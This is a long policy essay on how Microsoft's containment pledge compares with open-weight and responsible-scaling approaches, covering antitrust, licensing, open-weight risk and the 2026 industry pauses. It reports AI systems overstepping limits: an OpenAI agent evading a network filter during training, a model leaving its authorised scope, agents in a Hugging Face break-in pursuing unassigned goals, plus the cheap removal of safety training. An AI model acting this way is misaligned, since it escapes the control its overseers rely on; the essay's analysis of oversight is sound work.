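Nadella and Suleyman both called for restraint within days of Amodei's essay on slowing down. On 13 September Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and independent evaluators inside AI companies (Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). In his interview with Herrera the next day, Suleyman called for coordination through disclosure to third parties. In a memo to employees, Nadella also supported outside testing and warned that companies would lose their permission to operate if they did not take the time to make AI safe, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*微软CEO据报内部发文倡重视AI安全 呼应Anthropic等同行近期呼吁*).

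Disclosure would help in an assurance game, because each company could see whether the others were holding back. In the table's game, it would raise d but leave F at zero. In these statements, neither executive proposed a limit on models, a date or a penalty. Suleyman declined to tell Herrera whether Microsoft would take part in a safety pact that Altman had said was coming, and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord two weeks later.

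In the same post Nadella called on the industry to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". This may be consistent with his support for pacing, since companies could spread existing models widely while improving new ones more slowly. But he also wrote that a handful of organisations must not control the development of superintelligence, and having more developers would make an agreement harder to keep. If each participant independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is about 73 per cent with three companies and 12 per cent with twenty.

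Microsoft also has a commercial reason to favour a slowdown. If the leaders improve their models more slowly, a company behind them has time to catch up. Microsoft's support for the proposal is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the same support from a company in the lead, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The companies have made some progress on detection since then. By December, according to thezvi, OpenAI had published figures on how well its basic models predict text over time and suggested that developers could use this measure to pace their work. In October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" safety standards across the industry (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Such standards would change the companies' incentives only if breaking them carried a penalty.

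### Competition law

American courts can treat an agreement among competitors to produce less much like an agreement to fix prices, and a safety motive may not protect the agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public, but the court rejected this defence.

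Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Mark Zuckerberg cited liability and competition when he refused to join the September calls for pacing. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against four rival companies now make the same argument. According to Herrera, AI executives had already suggested that a joint slowdown would need the government's consent. But that weekend Trump called the predictions of disaster exaggerated.

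Suleyman's proposal carries less legal risk than a joint slowdown. Companies can give test results to an independent body without agreeing how fast to develop their models, as long as the body doesn't pass commercial secrets between them. Legislation would be safer still, because a company that obeys a common legal limit doesn't need an agreement with its competitors. But competition law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down alone, so Microsoft can keep its pledge to stop without anyone's permission.

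### What restraint has cost Microsoft

Microsoft has held back AI products before. In 2020 it promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it. In 2024 it said it had no plans for a product using VALL-E 2, a system that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. These decisions presumably cost it some sales, but they concerned what people might do with the technology, not whether Microsoft could control it.

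As of early December 2026, Microsoft was not publicly known to have cancelled or delayed any of its own models because it could not contain them. The closest examples since November 2025 are limits on particular uses and customers. Microsoft gave up whatever it might have earned from erotic role play, and it released MAI Cyber 2 Flash to only a small group at first. A company can cancel or delay a model under competitive pressure, since both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that year.

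The absence of a case doesn't prove that the pledge is empty, because Microsoft's general models seem to be behind the leaders' and may not yet have reached the point at which it would apply. But there is no evidence yet that Microsoft would keep the pledge if that required a serious sacrifice. Suleyman told Albergotti that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control, and called this "a very tough tradeoff". Microsoft will face this tradeoff in earnest when one of its models is ready to sell but fails the company's own standard for control, while a competitor is already selling something similar.

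## Whether containment protects large firms from open-source rivals

A company that holds back alone loses business to its competitors, but a law that holds everyone back can help the companies best able to comply. Many open-source developers think containment would protect Microsoft and a few other large firms in this way. (In AI, people often call a model open source when its developer has published only the weights.)

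In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Entrenchment only requires that established firms become harder to challenge, so a rule can cause it even if the people who wrote it cared only about safety. Critics claim that large AI companies want to shut out their rivals, but they also make a separate claim, which has better evidence, that licences and similar rules would shut out rivals regardless of anyone's intent.

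### The proposals of 2023

Suleyman was running Inflection when he called for government licences. He told Axios that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation", and that companies would welcome government involvement once their models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection would have models of that size within 18 months, so the rules he wanted would soon have applied to his own company.

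Suleyman opposed publishing the weights of future frontier models, but not those of models that already existed. He told Marketplace that only about 20 organisations could train really powerful models, and that he worried about a world in which 200 million people could. One critic compared his plan to stopping rain by catching it in your hands. He accepted the comparison, but thought people had to discuss the plan anyway.

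Microsoft had already published a more detailed plan in *Governing AI* (2023), which has a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith. The paper appeared in May, a week after Sam Altman asked Congress to introduce licensing. It proposed a new agency that would license both the developers of "highly capable" models and the data centres that run them. Developers would announce large training runs in advance, test for dangerous abilities, bring in outside testers and monitor their models after release. Data centres would have to meet security standards.

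Microsoft also borrowed the "know your customer" rule from banking, which requires banks to check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Cloud companies would do the same for sensitive uses of AI, and might report very large training runs to the regulator. In July Microsoft repeated its support for licences and identity checks, and said the aim was to keep highly capable models from "bad actors". In October it told the British government that it wanted licensing coordinated globally, according to AGORA's copy of its submission.

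The plan gave smaller developers some protection. Microsoft said it did not want to regulate the "rich ecosystem" of existing models, and a developer could run its own licensed data centre instead of renting from a large cloud company. But the extent of the protection depended on the threshold for requiring a licence. Microsoft suggested basing the threshold on training compute at first and on dangerous capabilities later. At a Senate hearing that September, Smith said licensing was difficult partly because the right threshold was hard to find, according to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2023).

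### How a licence could shut out rivals

Much of the cost of a licence is fixed. Suppose that complying costs every company $2 million a year. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance. Microsoft, which had revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, would spend less than a thousandth of 1 per cent.

A high threshold would spare the start-up. Take a threshold of 10^26 calculations, and assume that an H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its full speed and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching the threshold would take

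10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about $140 million. A developer with that much to spend can find another $2 million. But if computing became 30 per cent cheaper every year, the same training run would cost only about $14 million after six and a half years, and the licence would add 14 per cent to the bill. A fixed compute threshold therefore weighs more and more on small developers unless lawmakers keep raising it.

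Under Microsoft's plan, the regulator would license a powerful model for "permitted uses in a licensed AI data center", with monitoring after release. A developer that publishes its weights can't comply, however much it spends, because it can't control where people run the copies. For models above the threshold, the rules would have amounted to a ban on open weights, although Microsoft didn't propose one. They would have stopped a rich company like Meta as well as a start-up.

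Identity checks create a conflict of interest for Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and also makes models. Microsoft would pass the cost of the checks on to its many customers, while a small cloud company would have to spread the cost of a similar system over far fewer. A start-up that trained a competing model on Azure might also have to explain its plans to Microsoft. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by having customers report directly to the regulator and by forbidding cloud staff to pass anything on to the people who build models.

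### What the companies wanted

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, is one of the best-known critics of licensing. He called it a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in remarks reported by SiliconANGLE (2023). He argued in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023) that some large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

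In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He did not mention Suleyman or Microsoft in that sentence. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he later made a similar charge against Anthropic after it reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, and so did President Trump's adviser David Sacks.

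Some of the companies' own statements support the critics. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping the company's models closed (Fortune, 2023). But keeping its own models closed is different from asking the government to close everyone else's. Suleyman acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that arguing against open source while running a well-funded AI company was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", but said he still believed he was right.

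The companies' lobbying is less consistent with the charge. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors should have supported both the bill and an approval requirement.

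Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in early 2024, when they interviewed AI policy experts who did not work for companies developing general-purpose models. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The accusers have interests too. Meta was publishing its models when LeCun made his accusation, and Ng's investments do better if start-ups can build on free models. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations of capture are sincere, and cite LeCun among their examples. Nearly everyone in this dispute would gain from winning it, so motives are a poor guide to which rules are good.

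### Rules for products instead of models

Ng would regulate what people do with AI, not the models. He compares a model to an electric motor: a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so governments regulate weapons and medical devices instead of motors. He would also demand more openness from a service with 100 million users than from a project with 100. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng adds that restricting open models would entrench the American lead by making it harder for other countries to catch up, which American lawmakers have little reason to prevent.

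His case depends heavily on how small he thinks the danger is. In a deliberately rough calculation, he put the chance that one of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity in the next hundred years at less than 0.1 per cent. He gave less than 1 per cent each to the chance that other AI systems fail to stop it and the chance that it gains the means. Multiplied together, these come to less than one in ten million. If that is right, the danger justifies almost no loss of competition. But the second estimate relies on AI systems policing one another, and the agents in the Hugging Face break-in worked together instead. Rules for products would not have covered those agents, which were still experimental. Agents, unlike motors, can also do things that their users never asked for.

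LeCun (2023) told the Senate in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* that AI should not develop "behind closed doors by a handful of companies". He argued that outsiders who can examine a model find its flaws sooner, though he accepted that not every model should be open. Stability AI pointed out in its *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that a hospital or a government office can run an open model on its own machines without handing confidential data to another company.

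Jeremy Howard, an open-source developer, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting access is dangerous. He says it would leave the most powerful technology only to those rich enough to train models or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that such groups could become more powerful than any state. Suleyman can't easily dismiss this, because he told 80,000 Hours that the misuse of centralised power was "equally bad". But publishing the weights also gives the model to people who would have stolen it, so Howard's argument is a better reason to restrain licence-holders than to have no licences.

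### How much risk open weights add

The relevant risk of a published model is its marginal risk, the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with closed models, older open models and the internet. Suleyman was judging this risk in 2023 when he played down the danger of Llama 2.

Evidence on how much risk open models add was scarce for a long time. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, found that most of the misuse studies it reviewed had not compared open models with the alternatives, so nobody could say how much risk the models added. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep watching for signs that this had changed.

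OpenAI ran a more direct test in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. It tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible by training it further in biology and hacking. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling, and did only slightly better in biology than other open models. This is good evidence that this one release added little risk, but OpenAI had an interest in publishing the models, and the result can't be applied to the stronger models of 2026.

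Safety training gives little protection once the weights are public. Suleyman had said that removing it required significant expertise, but within two months researchers at Palisade Research reported stripping it from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. He was more accurate in guessing that dangerous knowledge would be hard to restore if developers left it out of the training data. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the data for a small model. The model learned little of the missing material from 10,000 steps of training meant to teach it, although it could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Developers can therefore make some models safer and still release their weights.

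The clearest harm from open models so far is AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 2,978 illegal images of this kind on a single dark-web forum, and reported that offenders preferred open image generators they could run at home. A licence for frontier models would not have covered these generators, which were small and cheap to train. This supports Ng's view that size is a poor measure of danger, though it also shows that people can keep misusing an open model after its developer discovers the problem, because the developer can't withdraw it.

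A closed model is easier to deal with at that point. Anthropic, for example, could close the attackers' accounts when it discovered the cyberattack that LeCun accused it of exploiting. Suleyman also expected open models to stay two to three years behind the frontier, which would have given the world time to see what closed models could do first. The lag has been shorter.

### What compliance costs small companies

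No Western country has licensed frontier models, so the best evidence on costs comes from other rules. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examines the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. A week later, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. This may be partly because cautious customers prefer well-known suppliers when a law is new, so small companies can lose business even if they comply.

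Rules for products can be just as hard on small companies. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company selling a high-risk AI product might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the required quality controls, and about €71,400 a year to maintain them. Far more small companies sell AI products than train frontier models, so Ng's alternative of regulating products could burden more of them than a licence with a high threshold would.

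China is a partial counterexample. Since 2023 companies there have had to register generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public, and officials had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Chinese companies still became leading publishers of open weights. But China's rules cover public services and are largely about political content, so the Chinese case is little evidence of what a licence restricting the weights themselves would do.

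Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. California's frontier AI law applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. This removes most of the cost problem, but a developer with little revenue could still publish a model as dangerous as any large company's.

### Microsoft's own open models

Microsoft publishes and hosts open models, which weakens the charge that it wants to eliminate them. It has published the weights of its small Phi models, and in April 2025 Suleyman's own division published MAI-DS-R1, a modified version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Microsoft also hosts other developers' open models on Azure. In its 2023 submission to the British government, it said that it switched on safety filters by default for the Llama 2 models it hosted.

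Microsoft has a reason to like open models, since customers who don't pay for a model may still pay Microsoft for the computers that run it. It would gain even more from a rule that let people run powerful open models only in licensed data centres. Microsoft's support for such a rule would deserve more suspicion than its support for testing or incident reports.

### Which measures are worth the cost

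The measures differ greatly in how much competition they sacrifice for safety.

| Measure | Burden on small and open developers | Likely gain in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Licences above a low or outdated compute threshold | Heavy, and heavier as computing gets cheaper | Small, since many of the models would be harmless |
| Licensed data centres for all advanced models | Rules out open weights and favours large clouds | Large for the few models that could cause mass harm, small for the rest |
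| Identity checks on customers who rent thousands of chips | Light, because few customers rent so many | Moderate for secret training runs, none for downloaded models |
| A trial period on the developer's servers before publication | A delay of some months | Moderate, because the developer can still withdraw the model |
| Free government testing before release | Very light | Large if the government can act on a bad result |

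A low compute threshold and a general requirement to use licensed data centres are the worst trade-offs. Free testing is the best, because it gives small developers a service that only large ones can now afford. Microsoft's 2023 commitments also included support for a public pool of computing power for researchers, which helps outsiders. The company promised academics more access to models on its own servers too, but that would leave them dependent on Microsoft.

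A trial period is worth having if p × H is greater than B, where p is the chance that the trial reveals a serious danger, H is the harm avoided by not publishing, and B is the benefit of having the weights sooner. If p is 1 per cent, H must be more than 100 times B. A model that might help someone start a pandemic would easily meet that condition, but an ordinary writing assistant would not.

If such a model failed its tests, the government would have to ban its publication altogether. This ban is the harshest measure for open developers, but it can also be the best justified if the tests measure what the model can do and apply equally to Meta, Microsoft and a start-up.

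## Containment, openness and responsible scaling compared

Most leading developers test a model's capabilities before they release it, but they disagree about what to do if the results are alarming. Microsoft AI favors containment. In 2024 Meta argued that publishing a model's weights usually makes people safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow versions of responsible scaling, in which a company keeps building stronger models and adds safeguards when those models reach measured capability thresholds.

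| Question | Containment (Microsoft AI) | Openness (Meta in 2024) | Responsible scaling (Anthropic in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main danger? | AI that people can't control | A few companies or governments controlling AI | Dangerous abilities arriving before the safeguards do |
| What reduces it? | Enforceable limits on what a system can do and reach | Wide access, outside inspection and many defenders | Regular tests, and safeguards that grow with the model's abilities |
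| Who decides? | Company executives | The developer before publication, every user afterwards | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board |
| What would make the firm stop? | A system that might "run away", or a risk it can't reduce | A grave danger found before publication | A clear lead over rivals, or rivals with better safeguards |
| What does it cost the firm? | Some autonomy and capability | Income from selling access | Delays, security spending and part of its lead |

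### Meta's case for open models

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* to accompany Llama 3.1, then Meta's strongest model. His case was partly commercial, since Meta earns its money from advertising and lost little by giving a model away. He also didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed model, after Apple's rules had for years limited what Meta could build for phones.

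On safety, he separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He argued that outsiders can inspect an open model and find faults that might cause accidents. As for misuse, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can keep a criminal gang in check because they own far more computers and can run the models at greater scale. He added that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies can steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

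The argument about scale works well for spam and fraud, where a large company can scan every message, but badly for biology, because computing power can't undo an infection. The point about theft is also weaker than it looks, because a thief gives the model to one government, which will probably keep it secret, while publication gives it to everyone.

Zuckerberg always left room for Meta to withhold some models. In the spring of 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities were qualitatively different and publishing it seemed irresponsible. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) set thresholds for such decisions. The company would not release a model that gave significant help with a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and would stop developing one that made such an attack possible for the first time. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote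 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

Meta now publishes the weights of some models and withholds others, as Microsoft does. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, without releasing its weights. In August, Hindustan Times reported, it released Muse Glimmer as an open-weight model, and Zuckerberg urged the American government to lower the barriers for such models. In September he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Safety may not fully explain the retreat from openness, because a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on AI has more reason to charge for it.

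### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Responsible scaling rests on if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain protections in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends adopting such rules before anyone can fully justify them. He argues that careful research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should treat their first rules like an early software product and improve them in use. He suggests that critics focus less on a rule's rigor and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company settles the questions it left open.

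Letting a company revise its own commitments is sensible for a rule about testing methods. It works less well for a promise to stop, because other people rely on the promise when they plan, and the company can revise it just when keeping it becomes expensive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon;
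- a model that can stand in for the few experts able to invent a new weapon of this kind;
- a model with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of its successor;
- a model that automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up.

For the first, Anthropic keeps filters that block dangerous requests, limits exemptions to trusted users, and protects the model weights from theft. For the second, it applies protections that are at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

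The fourth is harder to define precisely. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and looks set to accelerate further. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective training, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

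In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This may not mean that Anthropic is close to its threshold, because METR seems to have compared actual progress with what it would have been without AI, and the threshold also requires progress to be twice as fast as it ever was before. If other causes of progress slowed, AI could double the speed of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

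OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and includes early-warning tests so that the company can prepare before a model reaches one. The company then decides separately how well to guard the model's weights and how widely to deploy it. Both frameworks cover hacking, but Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for it.

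### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It sorted models and safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and Europe built on these frameworks.

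Anthropic had already softened its promises before 2026. It originally promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without the detailed level 4 warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

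The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic removed the pledge to pause and moved its most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections. It also began to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

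Its main reason was competition. If a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, it loses its influence and they set the pace. Williams and Freund add another reason. When crossing a threshold meant an expensive pause, the company had an incentive to conclude that its model hadn't crossed it. Removing the pause makes it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous.

The revised policy still commits Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause in a close race with at least one rival that lacks strong safeguards,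 the situation it thought likely enough to rewrite the policy for.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the change broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were less troubled. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and an escape clause in the old policy already let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without them. They conclude that an honest weak commitment is better than a strong one that nobody will keep. This is persuasive about Anthropic's candour, but the old pledge also had a public use, because breaking it would have caused a scandal. A report that calls the risk high and then defends the release will attract less attention.

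### The pauses of 2026

Within months of the rewrite, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards) for two weeks. It had also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold, and restarted it ten days later. At the end of August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cyber tests run with outside organisations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

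On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. A few days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

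OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of what it did without being asked, which is the kind of failure that Microsoft's rules on human control are meant to prevent. Capability thresholds, by contrast, measure what a model could do if asked. Most of the other pauses also followed incidents, so the firms known for responsible scaling stopped mainly for reasons that Suleyman would call containment.

The companies were sincere enough about these pauses to accept the financial cost, but they chose when each one began and ended. By early December OpenAI already had a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

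### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the whole industry. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had started to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

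His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed.

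Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous agents from models too weak to act as agents. Current models can deceive and attack, so he believes studying them for an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Whether he is right depends on how much of what researchers learn will apply to far more capable systems.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the industry leaders Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, but Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". Musk's support was limited, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding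 them would do nothing about agents that escape during testing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

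The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly new models arrive. If a company normally finishes one every G days and has to wait w days before using it, its pace falls by at most

w / (G + w).

With a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait slows progress by no more than 10 per cent, and a 90-day wait by no more than 43 per cent. The true figures would be lower, since researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. But if AI cut the cycle to 30 days, the same waits could slow progress by up to 32 and 75 per cent. A fixed wait therefore slows progress much less today than it would if AI began rapidly improving itself, which is when people would most need to slow it.

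The weak point is enforcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either the delay or the 14-day rule, and that the company decides which work is exempt as safety research. The article points out that Anthropic listed its shares eleven days before the essay appeared and kept releasing products throughout the autumn. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's investor prospectus mentions the delay and a false statement there could bring legal trouble.

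Embedded evaluators could check such rules from inside, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also criticizes Amodei for promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, without explaining how the company would find this out. Suleyman also promises to stop, and he doesn't explain how he would know when to do so either.

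### A model that can break into computers

Suppose a developer discovers, a week before release, that its new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. That ability would also help the people who repair the software.

A firm that followed Zuckerberg's 2024 argument would lean towards publishing its model, so that all defenders, not just one company's customers, got it at once. But attackers would get it on the same day, and the firm couldn't take it back. Under Meta's own framework, the company would not publish a model that gave significant help with a catastrophic attack, even though the general argument favours publishing.

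Under responsible scaling, the firm would rate the model, add filters and account checks, and release it in stages. Containment would have the firm start with its own testing, by checking whether its test environment can contain a model that is good at hacking and cutting the model's network access before running another test. The firm would consider releasing the model to customers only after that, and would stop if the limits failed.

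Firms acted much more alike in 2026 than these positions suggest. On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest rating, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group received the full abilities. The rating changed which version customers got but didn't stop the release. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

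Anthropic at first restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations that defend important software. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's policy didn't require this. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite had removed the policy's references to cyber operations without explanation. Anthropic therefore held the model back over a danger that its written rules no longer covered. The decision reflects well on its judgement in this case, but it is also evidence against the idea that outsiders can predict a company's behaviour from its thresholds.

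Microsoft, too, started by limiting MAI Cyber 2 Flash to a few customers, so staged access has become the common answer. A simple example shows why. Suppose that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with early access repair half of the remaining ones every month. The number still open after t months is

1,000 × 0.5^t.

After four months, about as long as Anthropic held Mythos back, about 63 of the 1,000 flaws would remain. Publishing the model on the first day would have exposed all 1,000. If another developer published an equally capable model after three months, attackers would find 125. Real repairs go more slowly, because owners have to install them, and the next model will find new flaws. Advocates of openness also fairly object to how early access is given out, since a volunteer who maintains an important program may not get it.

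### How much the doctrines still differ

The large American developers barely disagree anymore about whether to publish the most powerful models. All of them, including Meta, now keep at least some of their strongest systems closed, and the dispute is now about models behind the frontier. Thresholds don't distinguish the doctrines either, since Microsoft's framework has levels and safeguards much like OpenAI's.

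Their statements differ most plainly in how they treat competitors. Suleyman's pledge to stop has no exception for a rival that carries on, whereas Anthropic makes its firmest commitments depend on what rivals do. His promise is stronger on paper, but Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed models, and no comparable decision by Microsoft is public. Both companies have also gone further than Microsoft in letting outsiders watch. Anthropic publishes its reasons for continuing and has METR's evaluators inside the company, while Suleyman has mostly listed the difficulties of such an arrangement. Under all three doctrines, people inside the firm decide whether to release a model, so outside scrutiny may matter more than which doctrine the firm claims to follow.

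Microsoft also claims to be building something different. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'* quotes Suleyman saying the company will "happily trade some autonomy for control". If it did so consistently, its products would differ greatly from those of Anthropic and OpenAI. So far, like them, it sells coding agents and trains large general models.

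Microsoft and Anthropic disagree about what to teach a model about itself. Microsoft's draft code states that its models are not conscious, while Anthropic tells Claude in a training document that its moral status is uncertain. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues that a system trained to think it may deserve rights will start to act as if it has them, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* reports that he also considers the evidence circular, because developers put ideas about an inner life into the training and the model then repeats them. Anthropic holds that nobody knows whether such a system has interests that matter, that the possibility is serious enough to justify caution, and that training Claude to deny it confidently would go beyond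 the evidence. Suleyman also objects to Anthropic's wish that Claude feel free to refuse as a "conscientious objector", a phrase he finds loaded, as Constantin (2026) reports in *We must not sleepwalk*. But Anthropic's document also asks Claude not to express disagreement through deception, sabotage or resistance to being shut down. Both companies have a stake in the argument, since Microsoft both competes with Anthropic and invests in it, and Anthropic is defending its own product. Suleyman's claim that such training makes a model harder to control is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on material that differs only in the passages about its moral status, giving both copies tools, and counting how often each one resists correction.
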